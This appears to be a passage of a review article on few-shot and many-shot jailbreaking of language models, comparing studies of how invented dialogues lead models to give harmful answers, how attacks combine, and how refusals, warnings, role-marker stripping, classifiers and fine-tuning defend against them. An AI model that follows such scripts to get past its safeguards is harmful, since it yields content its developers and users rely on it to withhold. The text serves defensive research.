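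A falling NLL can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily on Llama 3.1 8B while the success rate stayed close to zero for most numbers of demonstrations. They point out that NLL tends to fall as a text gets longer, whatever the text is about. Some of the fall may also come from the model picking up the style and layout of the answers.

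Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six ordinary tests, including general knowledge and logical reasoning, using the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0. This supports the idea that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern. If developers changed a model to stop it from learning harmful patterns, they might also make it worse at learning useful ones.

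### Larger models and combined attacks

Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to have larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. This is worrying because the models that could do the most harm would also be the easiest to attack in this way.

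It would be wrong to treat it as a general law of model size, though.

On two ordinary tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, results from an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters fitted a formula with the same exponent for every model size. Size changed only a separate term that moved the curve up or down. The formula did not fit results on the psychopathy items, so whether larger models learn faster from examples seems to depend on the task.

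Combining many-shot jailbreaking with another attack can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Anil and colleagues added a simple attack from Alexander Wei and colleagues' study that pushes the model to begin its answer compliantly, and this raised the success rate at every prompt length they tried. On HarmBench, combinations with other attacks raised the success rate with 128 demonstrations from 31% to around 40%.

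In the worked example, a second attack that halved C from 10 to 5 would cut the number of demonstrations needed from 100 to 25. Combining attacks could therefore remove much of the protection that a developer expected from a short context window.

Combining many demonstrations with another attack did not always help. A machine-optimised suffix made harmful answers far more likely when there were no demonstrations, but it had much less effect in longer prompts. Each added demonstration moves the suffix, and the researchers suspect that it works only in certain positions.

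### Why did twenty examples work on GPT-4?

The claim that five demonstrations fail agrees with the In-Context Attack's result on GPT-4, but the two studies' results differ with more demonstrations. Zeming Wei and colleagues reached an 81% success rate with twenty demonstrations, while Claude 2.0 answered at most 6% of requests in any category with sixteen and at most 18% with thirty-two.

The most obvious difference is the model. Claude 2.0 was one of the most robust models on HarmBench and refused every request that came without an attack, while GPT-4 complied with 11% of such requests in Zeming Wei and colleagues' tests.

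The two papers also tested different requests. Zeming Wei and colleagues used AdvBench, while Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training write new questions that would break AI companies' usage policies, then checked a sample by hand. Both papers used HarmBench, but their results on it aren't directly comparable, because Anil and colleagues used only its 200 standard requests, while Zeming Wei and colleagues say they used it for its contextual and copyright requests.

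The third difference is how the researchers counted successes. Zeming Wei and colleagues combined a search for refusal phrases with a judge model, and Anil and colleagues used their prompted version of Claude 2.0. This difference could change the success rates by a fair amount, but probably not from 6% to 81%.

Neither study tested both models with the same script and the same requests, which would settle the matter. Anil and colleagues did include GPT-4, but they used a later version and tested it only on the personality items. The difference between the models seems the most likely main cause, because the two behaved so differently on bare requests.

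Anil and colleagues also wrote that the usual training is enough to stop the short version of the attack. That describes Claude 2.0 reasonably well, but not GPT-4 (0613), which was jailbroken with twenty demonstrations.

### Is it the examples or the length?

Every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer. If the attack succeeds more often as demonstrations are added, the model may be learning from them, or its refusals may become less reliable in any long prompt.

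Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their total length. They built three sets of harmful exchanges that each filled about 128,000 tokens, one with 128 long exchanges, one with 512 medium ones and one with 2,048 short ones. The success rate mostly followed the number of tokens and rose sharply near the maximum length for all three sets. If the number of examples were decisive, the set with 2,048 should have reached high success rates at a much shorter length. The number of exchanges mainly affected where the dip in the middle began.

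Length would also explain why harmless text, repeated text and meaningless text all worked in the tests. On the Llama models, such text was at least as effective as 512 different harmful exchanges, and larger models were more vulnerable to the meaningless text. Qwen 2.5 models resisted repeated and meaningless text better.

But nearly all of these prompts contained the "secret role" instruction, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The judge model was also instructed to look mainly at whether the target model had accepted or rejected the request, so it may have counted some useless answers as successes.

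*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that long, entirely harmless context can make some models less likely to refuse.

A prompt's length and its examples can both affect the result. In Anil and colleagues' tests, length and the number of examples always increased together, so the power law alone can't separate their effects. Long prompts of discrimination examples failed on deception requests, which is better evidence that the examples mattered.

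Length is a much weaker explanation for the In-Context Attack, which used short prompts. Kim and colleagues found the sharp rise near 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4 (0613) could take only 8,192. Nearing the model's own limit doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's results either. Twenty demonstrations fitted into its window, so ten of similar length would have filled at most about half of it, and ten already had a success rate of 46%. This argument is less secure for Llama-2-7b, because ten demonstrations might nearly have filled its smaller window.

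Kim and colleagues' success rates peaked early, at a number of examples well within the range of a few-shot prompt, but only when the instruction was itself a jailbreak attempt. With an ordinary instruction, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 mostly kept refusing after short runs of harmful examples, and often after quite long ones. The plain few-shot script that worked on the 2023 version of GPT-4 was apparently much less effective against these newer models, at least with examples taken from public datasets.

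## Can examples of refusal, warnings or filters stop the attack?

Two examples of refusal at the start of a prompt can stop a one-shot attack, but they only weaken a ten-shot attack, and even twenty do little against a many-shot one. A written warning worked much better than refusal examples in its one test against many-shot jailbreaking. Separate programs that check prompts and answers have the strongest evidence behind them, though their published tests cover only a few very dangerous subjects. Unlike further fine-tuning, none of these defences changes the model's weights.

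### Putting refusals in the prompt

In-Context Defense uses the same mechanism as the In-Context Attack. The developer collects a few harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and puts these exchanges before the user's message. The film assistant's developer might begin every conversation with two invented exchanges in which a user asks for an ending and the assistant declines.

Zeming Wei and colleagues took the requests from AdvBench and got the refusals by sending them to Vicuna without any attack. They compared the defence with Self-Reminder, an earlier method that adds an instruction to the system message to give only safe answers. The table shows the attack success rate on Vicuna-7b for four attacks that don't use demonstrations.

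| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | 1 refusal | 2 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 59% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| Suffix adapted to the defence | 95% | 85% | 81% | 75% |
| Readable prefix adapted to the defence (AutoDAN) | 91% | 88% | 86% | 81% |

The transferred suffix came from a search on two other models, so it wasn't tailored to Vicuna or the refusals. Two refusals cut its success rate from 60% to 4%. The search for the adapted suffix ran on Vicuna with the refusals in the prompt, and the rate fell only from 95% to 75%. The second result better indicates how well the defence would work against a determined attacker who knows about it. However, adapting the suffix this way requires access to the model's weights, which most users of a commercial model don't have.

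PAIR needs no such access. It uses a second language model to rewrite the request over up to 20 rounds. Two example refusals hardly affected PAIR on Vicuna, but they cut its success rate from 26% to 2% on Llama-2-7b and from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. Vicuna is weakly defended, so the refusals may have had less safety training to reinforce.

The defence seems to have little effect on ordinary performance. With two example refusals, Vicuna's average on GLUE, an older collection of language tests, fell from 70.3 to 69.8, while GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10, Vicuna went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 from 8.89 to 9.24. Vicuna took 2% longer to answer, and GPT-4 less than 1% longer.

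But neither benchmark is designed to measure the most likely side effect, refusing innocent requests that sound forbidden. For example, if the film assistant's prompt opens with two refusals to discuss endings, the assistant might also refuse to explain how directors usually plan an ending. Zeming Wei and colleagues argue that their defence avoids the false alarms that filters cause, but good scores on GLUE and MT-Bench are weak evidence for this.

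### Refusals against harmful examples

Zeming Wei and colleagues also used the In-Context Attack against In-Context Defense on Vicuna-7b. The prompt contained the developer's example refusals, then the attacker's harmful examples, then the target request.

| Defence | 1 harmful example | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 refusal | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 refusals | 1% | 36% | 56% |

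Two examples of refusal reduced the success rate of the one-shot attack to 1%, the same as for bare requests. Against ten harmful examples, they reduced it from 87% to 56%. That is a large reduction, but an assistant meant to keep film endings secret would still be useless if it gave away more than half of them.

The balance between harmful examples and refusals matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, as in the mixture theory, the second refusal should have helped about as much as the first. Instead, against ten harmful examples, the first refusal lowered the success rate by 28 points and the second by only 3. A third or fourth refusal might therefore achieve very little, although the experiment stopped at two.

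The effect of order is harder to judge because the refusals always came first, with the attacker's examples between them and the target request. The refusals may have failed because they were outnumbered or because they were further from the request, and a test with only one order can't separate these explanations. Zeming Wei and colleagues suggest that a developer could put the refusals after the user's text, but they give no results for this arrangement.

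The defender also has to choose the number of refusals in advance and include them in every conversation, most of which are harmless. An attacker can then add as many harmful examples as fit in the context window.

### Twenty refusals or a warning

Anil and colleagues tested In-Context Defense against much longer attack prompts. They recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 exchanges before every attack. Each attack contained 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations and ended with one of 256 target requests.

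The refusals lowered the success rate only slightly at every length tested. With 205 demonstrations, they lowered it from 61% to 54%. In the shortest scripts, the refusals outnumbered the harmful examples, but those scripts rarely worked on Claude 2.0 even without the refusals. A developer could add more refusals for longer attacks, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the scale of each attack.

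The paper's main text mentions only requests from the deception category, but the appendix describes requests from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% rate without a defense is close to the 59% average across the four categories in the main experiment and well below the 73% for deception.

The same test included a second method, Cautionary Warning Defense, closely related to Self-Reminder. It puts a paragraph before the user's text, warning the model that the coming question may be an attempt to trick it and that refusing is acceptable. A shorter reminder follows the target request. With 205 demonstrations, this reduced the attack's success rate on 256 requests from 61% to 2%.

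Surprisingly, a few sentences of warning could outweigh 205 examples when 20 refusals could not. This may be because the warning describes the attack, so the model can treat the script as a trick instead of a record of how it behaves. The reminder's position may also help, since it is the last text before the model's answer. The two defences differed in both respects, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. Self-Reminder's modest results on Vicuna suggest that a warning is not always so effective, although those tests used different attacks on a much weaker model.

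The 2% figure needs caution for two other reasons. First, the attack used ordinary many-shot prompts that weren't adapted to the warning. In-Context Defense also looked excellent against an attack of that kind, with a rate of 4%, but did much worse against an adapted one. Second, Anil and colleagues didn't test how the warning affects ordinary use, a trade-off they leave to future work. A model that reads a warning about trickery before every question might become evasive with honest users, even though the warning adds that the question may be harmless.

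In their plain-language account of the study, Anil and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had already adopted some mitigations and was still examining how prompt-based methods affected the usefulness of its models. They also noted that shortening the context window would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but would make the models less useful to everyone who needs long inputs. A shorter window would do less to stop few-shot jailbreaks, which already worked in the small context windows of 2023.

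### Who may write the assistant's turns?

A few-shot jailbreak relies on lines attributed to the assistant that it never wrote, so developers can also restrict who may supply them. Consumer chat products already had this restriction at the time of the many-shot study, so people without programming access could not use the plain script.

This restriction doesn't make the model better at resisting the script, though. A programmer who builds an application can also stop its users from inserting false replies into the history by having the software store the conversation and accept only the newest user message.

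Users can still type a dialogue inside a single message. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested a partial remedy called input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips the official role markers from anything a user types. The invented replies are then no longer marked as the assistant's own turns, and any speaker labels left are ordinary text.

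The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of examples, three with answers to harmful questions and one with insults. The longest prompts contained 48 examples in three of the sets and 28 in the other. Without protection, the model was highly vulnerable at these lengths. Removing the official markers alone eliminated the jailbreaks in three of the four sets, as judged by two language models.

That result seems to contradict the earlier finding that unusual speaker labels made the attack on Claude 2.0 slightly more effective. The studies used different models and chat formats, which may explain the discrepancy. Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of particular insulting replies, while Ackerman and Panickssery looked at the answers the model gave. When Ackerman and Panickssery measured probabilities too, sanitisation made the insulting replies less probable overall, but each further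 example still raised the probability as quickly as before. A longer prompt might have produced more insults, so a defence that works within a window of about 8,000 tokens may not work in a window of a million.

Sanitisation also can't remove everything that makes a passage sound like an assistant. Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on how a passage sounds, so stripping markers may not be enough for every model.

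### Checking the prompt and the answer

A classifier here is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores text for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, explanations of high-school chemistry are permitted and methods for purifying restricted chemicals are forbidden. A language model without harmlessness training then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

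The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the software cuts off the answer if the score passes a threshold. This is well suited to stopping few-shot jailbreaks. Suppose five invented exchanges have led the film assistant to start revealing the end of *The Glass Harbour*. The classifier receives only the new reply, so the invented exchanges can't influence its score. It only has to detect that the reply gives away an ending. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that this classifier mitigates.

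The input classifier should also have plenty to detect, since an In-Context Attack contains several harmful requests with full answers. Simpler filters that look for strings of gibberish would miss this attack because its examples are ordinary prose.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the estimate is very uncertain, and their methods included few-shot attacks. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. These results are encouraging, but they don't give a success rate for few-shot attacks, because participants chose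 their own methods and could drop any that didn't seem promising.

The prototype was also far too strict for real use. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

### What do the classifiers cost?

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. On 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds the classifiers had not been trained on, the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and running the model with them took 23.7% more computing than running it alone. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it mainly affects people with a legitimate interest in that subject.

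Sharma and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model as the classifier, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. The specially trained classifiers blocked more attacks, caused fewer additional refusals and used less computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses much less computation. It first applies a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces as it works. If the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. Unlike the earlier output classifier, this second model considers the answer together with the prompt, which helps when the answer's meaning depends on the question.

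The researchers ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of these may have been harmful, so the share flagged by mistake may be lower. The classifiers used 3.5% as much computing as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the previous system. This can't be compared directly with the 23.7% figure, which is a share of the computing used by the model itself.

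The new system also held up well in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks by testers. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that got such answers to all eight. But such results depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

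These percentages combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how well a plain script with ten or twenty examples would work. The tests also cover only weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers aren't designed to block insults to the user or much of AdvBench, which includes threats and misinformation. A low refusal rate is also easier to achieve with so few subjects, and a filter for every kind of harmful request would probably make more mistakes.

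Developers who build on a company's model can add checks for their own rules. Anthropic's guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends having a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 screen each user's text before the main model receives it. It also suggests system prompts that set out the limits and tell the model how to refuse, much as Self-Reminder does. For users who keep trying to get past the safeguards, it suggests throttling or bans. The film assistant's developer could use all of these to keep it from revealing endings, which a weapons classifier would not cover.

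## What do these attacks show about how safety training generalises?

Safety training carries over only partly to prompts that contain example dialogues. In the most detailed experiments, more safety training made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but adding examples still raised the likelihood as quickly as before. A later study largely stopped this increase in one small model by training it on the attack itself.

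### Two explanations from 2023

Alexander Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model to continue text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can force a choice between safety and the other objectives. For example, an attacker might tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow that opening.

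Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it hasn't learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. Under the Base64 attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests, compared with only 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand the encoded text.

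Both ideas partly fit a few-shot jailbreak. After five invented exchanges that give away film endings, the aims of continuing the text and following the user's examples both favour giving away a sixth, while safety training favours a refusal. The prompt is also probably unlike most conversations in the film assistant's safety training, where the assistant would not already have broken its rule five times.

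Competing objectives can't easily explain why more examples make the attack more likely to work, though. A single demonstration already creates the conflict, yet one had no effect on GPT-4, while ten often worked. The idea doesn't specify how strong each objective is. It's also very flexible, because one can describe almost any successful jailbreak as helpfulness outweighing safety.

Mismatched generalisation doesn't easily explain why the assistant answers the target request. A request in Base64 looks nothing like the requests a model has learned to refuse, but the question about *The Glass Harbour* is in plain English, and the assistant refuses it when it comes alone. For the explanation to hold, the unfamiliar part has to be the dialogue around the question. If that unfamiliarity is the whole problem, training on such dialogues should solve it.

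Alexander Wei and colleagues grouped their few-shot prompt with attacks that dictate an answer's opening or style, which they explained mostly by competing objectives. But the prompt also used a data format, and they listed unusual output formats among the things safety training may not cover. The few-shot prompt was the only attack under which GPT-4 failed to answer the harmless question about a unicorn. The examples may have set up such a strong pattern that a harmless question no longer fitted it.

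The researchers couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so their evidence for both explanations was indirect. Almost two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were "insufficiently understood".

Alexander Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. The usual reinforcement learning objective penalises a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so training gives up some safety to keep the model close to that behaviour. Larger models also gain abilities that safety training may not cover. In-context learning is one such ability, and the larger Claude models in the many-shot study learned faster from harmful examples.

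### What did more training change?

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during training to see whether training changed its intercept or its exponent.

They began with ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning on conversations between people and an AI assistant. Both raised the intercept for insulting replies, and reinforcement learning also raised it for deception, but neither lowered the exponent. For the film assistant, this would mean that training made it less likely to reveal an ending when asked without any examples, but each further example still helped the attacker as much as before.

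Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which can make any particular text less likely, harmful or not. This could raise the intercept without making the model safer, but it was not the main cause of the rise. When Anil and colleagues adjusted the temperature, a setting that spreads the probability out again, the best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with its rise during training.

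Next, they trained a model on the attack itself. Each training prompt contained one to ten demonstrations. The demonstration questions, their answers and the target request could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. With the film assistant, the training data would include scripts full of spoilers that end in a polite refusal, and scripts of ordinary film talk that end in an ordinary reply. The ordinary scripts should keep the model from treating every long dialogue as an attack.

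The supervised version of this training used about a billion tokens. Anil and colleagues then tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations and found that the intercept had risen again, but the exponent for harmful answers was largely unchanged.

The results for harmless examples were different. After enough training, adding more of them no longer made a harmless answer more likely, probably because the model already gave such answers without examples. So this training could remove the effect of adding examples, but only for the kind of answer it rewarded, and it did not teach the model to ignore harmful examples.

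Targeted reinforcement learning had the same effect on harmful answers. Anil and colleagues took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks containing up to ten demonstrations. The scoring model penalised the model whenever it gave a harmful answer. The intercept rose but the exponent stayed the same, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts.

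Anil and colleagues concluded that the current combination of supervised and reinforcement learning is sufficient against the short attack but fails in long context windows. The failure in long contexts follows if the power law continues, because training left its exponent unchanged. Protection against the short attack depends on the intercept, which varies between models, so the usual training may not be sufficient for every model.

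### Does the prompt undo the training?

The philosopher Millière (2023) predicted something like this before the many-shot study, in *The Alignment Problem in Context*. He argued that in-context learning works like a temporary, "virtual" form of fine-tuning. Example dialogues with harmful answers would then have much the same effect as further training on such answers, except that the effect ends with the prompt. On this view, better safety training only means that an attacker needs a longer prompt.

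Fine-tuning can undo safety training with little data and few updates. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates to the weights, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. This makes it less surprising that ten or twenty examples in a prompt can have a large effect.

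Much of the research comparing in-context learning to training uses small artificial models and simplifying assumptions, as Millière acknowledges. The comparison also doesn't predict how many examples it takes to jailbreak a given model.

Millière drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Models are useful because they adapt to the prompt, and attackers exploit the same ability, so he doubted that developers could remove the weakness without severely damaging the models. Anil and colleagues shared the worry but didn't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning would work.

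### A small model that stopped following the examples

Ackerman and Panickssery tried such fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B in the study that also tested removing role markers. They used only about 4,000 training examples. Some were attacks with harmful answers or insults, each ending in a proper refusal or a polite reply, and only that last reply counted in the training. Others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

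The attacks contained 8 to 65 demonstrations. Half of the attacks used the official role markers. The other half put the whole script inside the user's message with made-up speaker labels, as an attacker would have to do if the company stripped the official markers.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the model's replies inappropriate when the scripts used the official markers. The longest scripts had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set, where they had 28. The model had not trained on questions from the second or third set.

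| Test set | 4 examples, before training | 4 examples, after | Longest script, before | Longest script, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 4% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 6% | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 3% | 7% | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 42% | 2% | 96% | 0% |

Four examples made the original model insult users in 42% of cases, and training almost eliminated this. With four examples, most of the changes for harmful requests are too small to mean much, including the apparent increase in the third set.

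The effect on the exponent matters more, because Anil and colleagues had failed to change it. In three of the four sets, the curve for harmful answers became flat or turned slightly upwards, so further examples no longer helped the attacker. In the first set, further examples still made harmful answers more likely, but more slowly than before.

The training did little damage to in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", without explaining the task. The trained model learned the rule from the examples as well as the original did. It also refused fewer innocent requests that sounded harmful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73.

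The training made replies slightly worse in long, friendly conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies to real users' chats, and preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the trained model's in 22%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. None of its replies was inappropriate, and the researchers suspect that more varied training conversations would reduce the difference.

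### Does this overturn the earlier pessimism?

The study refutes the strongest form of the pessimistic view, that fine-tuning can only raise the intercept. It also counts against Millière's expectation of a severe loss of ability, although one simple puzzle can't represent every use of in-context learning.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training included examples with made-up speaker labels. Without those examples, they say, the model's resistance did not extend beyond its training set. Script length is another likely reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so their model had to generalise to prompts up to three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery tested new questions, but never with scripts longer than those in training.

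Their results therefore don't show what would happen with several hundred examples. For the first set of harmful requests, they estimated that the attack would start to work on the trained model at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They described this as four times the model's context window, because they worked with a limit of 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker might well be able to use a 32,000-token script.

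The model was also small. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some of its resistance to scripts with strange labels came from failing to work out who was speaking. A larger model would probably be better at identifying the speaker, and it might also learn faster from harmful examples. The same training might still work on larger models, but it would need to be tested on much longer prompts.

### Was the problem missing training data?

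The simplest explanation for these results is that safety training didn't include dialogues in which the assistant has already misbehaved. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation in which the conversation, rather than the request, is unlike the training data. If so, training on such dialogues should make the examples lose their effect, even in similar dialogues the model has not seen.

A shortage of attack dialogues in safety training can't fully explain why these attacks work. Anil and colleagues trained a model on many attacks with up to ten demonstrations each, and it still learned from harmful examples in its prompt as quickly as before.

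Ackerman and Panickssery's results fit much better. Their model resisted questions from two sets it had not trained on, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden topics. The missing data may have been examples of varied length and layout. That would agree with *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, which describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its limited data. However, no experiment has yet separated the effects of length, layout and choice of model.

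### Did training only suppress the behaviour?

Safety training may instead make harmful answers improbable while leaving the model able to produce them. If so, more training of the usual kind should raise the intercept without lowering the exponent, and enough examples should bring the behaviour back. Anil and colleagues found almost exactly this, and the mixture model describes safety training in the same way. Millière cites evidence that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about its task without erasing what it learned before.

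Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the answers of the base version, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could suppress many harmful answers just by making the first few words of a refusal more likely.

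They also compared the predictions of base and safety-trained models at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less later. As the researchers supplied more harmful tokens at the start of a safety-trained model's answer, its rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

The usual training methods make this likely. Example answers written by people don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would do there.

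This could explain why a few demonstrations are so effective. Every invented answer in the script opens by complying, and the examples may need to change only the first few tokens of the model's next answer. Once the film assistant has written "In the last scene", its ordinary tendency to finish sentences is enough to produce the rest. Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from other attacks, though, so applying it to few-shot jailbreaks is an inference.

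Training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals improved their resistance to several of those attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another method, which suppresses unsafe tokens further into the answer. Across three models, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training, and the models also resisted prefilled answers better. But even if a model resists late in an answer, each demonstration it reads could still make it more likely to start complying.

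There is also evidence that models continue to detect harm while they write harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the model's internal activations there. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless text far better than those at the last word of the answer, and the signal became clearer as the answer got longer. The model may therefore only need to learn to act on information it already has, without relearning what is harmful.

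Some developers train models to reason in writing about safety rules before they answer. This should make the decision to refuse depend less on the first words of the answer. The film assistant, for example, might reason that the user wrote all five spoilers and that the rule still applies. But the reasoning follows the same prompt, so the examples could influence it too. Researchers would have to measure the effect of such training over a wide range of prompt lengths to find out whether it lowers the exponent or only raises the intercept.

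Ackerman and Panickssery's flat curves imply that training taught the model to give the example dialogues less weight, as well as making harmful answers less likely. If training had only made harmful answers less likely, further examples should still have raised their probability.

### Can the model tell who wrote the answers?

The last possible explanation is that the model treats the invented replies as its own. Training could encourage this mistake. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that text marked as the assistant's in training usually comes from the model itself and follows its rules, while text marked as the user's can contain anything. A fake reply marked as the assistant's would then look like an example of how the model behaves. If this is why the attack works, showing the model who wrote the replies should weaken it.

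Experiments with speaker labels give mixed support for this reading. Stripping the official markers helped protect Llama 3.1 8B, as the reading predicts, but unfamiliar labels did not protect Claude 2.0.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to mark authorship inside the model, using activation steering to push it towards treating the script as the user's. Small changes had no effect on the attack, and large ones also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Training the model with the steering in place never reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

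A less obvious method was much better at flattening the curves. They trained the model to predict both the fake assistant's bad replies and the real assistant's good one, hoping that it would learn to distinguish the two speakers. They abandoned this method because they feared that the model was also learning to behave badly.

Recognising that the user wrote the examples might not be enough for a model to resist the attack. Models are supposed to follow some user-written examples, such as word pairs that teach a translation task, so the model also has to decide not to follow the examples in the attack.

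The problem would remain even if the bad replies were genuine. Anil and colleagues worry that a model working towards a goal over a long period could learn from its own earlier actions and their rewards to ignore its safety training. This could happen even though the record of those actions was accurate and no one had attacked the model.

Mistaken authorship therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. Suppression best describes what the usual training did in Anil and colleagues' experiments, but the later study suggests that better training data can do more.

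### Is a higher intercept enough in practice?

An unchanged exponent is only a practical problem if an attacker can supply enough examples. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might therefore be enough to protect a model with a bounded context window.

The power law shows how strong this argument can be. If the curve has no floor, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given NLL is proportional to C^(1/α), where C is the intercept and α is the exponent. A higher intercept therefore helps the defence most when the exponent is small. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations by 1,024. An attack that needed 20 demonstrations would then need 20,480, or about seven million tokens at 340 tokens each.

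But a second jailbreak that halved the intercept would bring the number back down to 20. Because attackers can combine methods, Anil and colleagues doubt that a higher intercept is a lasting solution. Context windows may also keep growing, and a developer who relies on a limit would have to retest the model each time that limit increased.

The argument for a higher intercept is much stronger for few-shot jailbreaks. The exponent has little effect over a script of at most twenty demonstrations, so a sufficiently high intercept can stop the attack even if the model still learns from every example. Developers can check this directly by testing scripts of that length, alone and combined with other known attacks.
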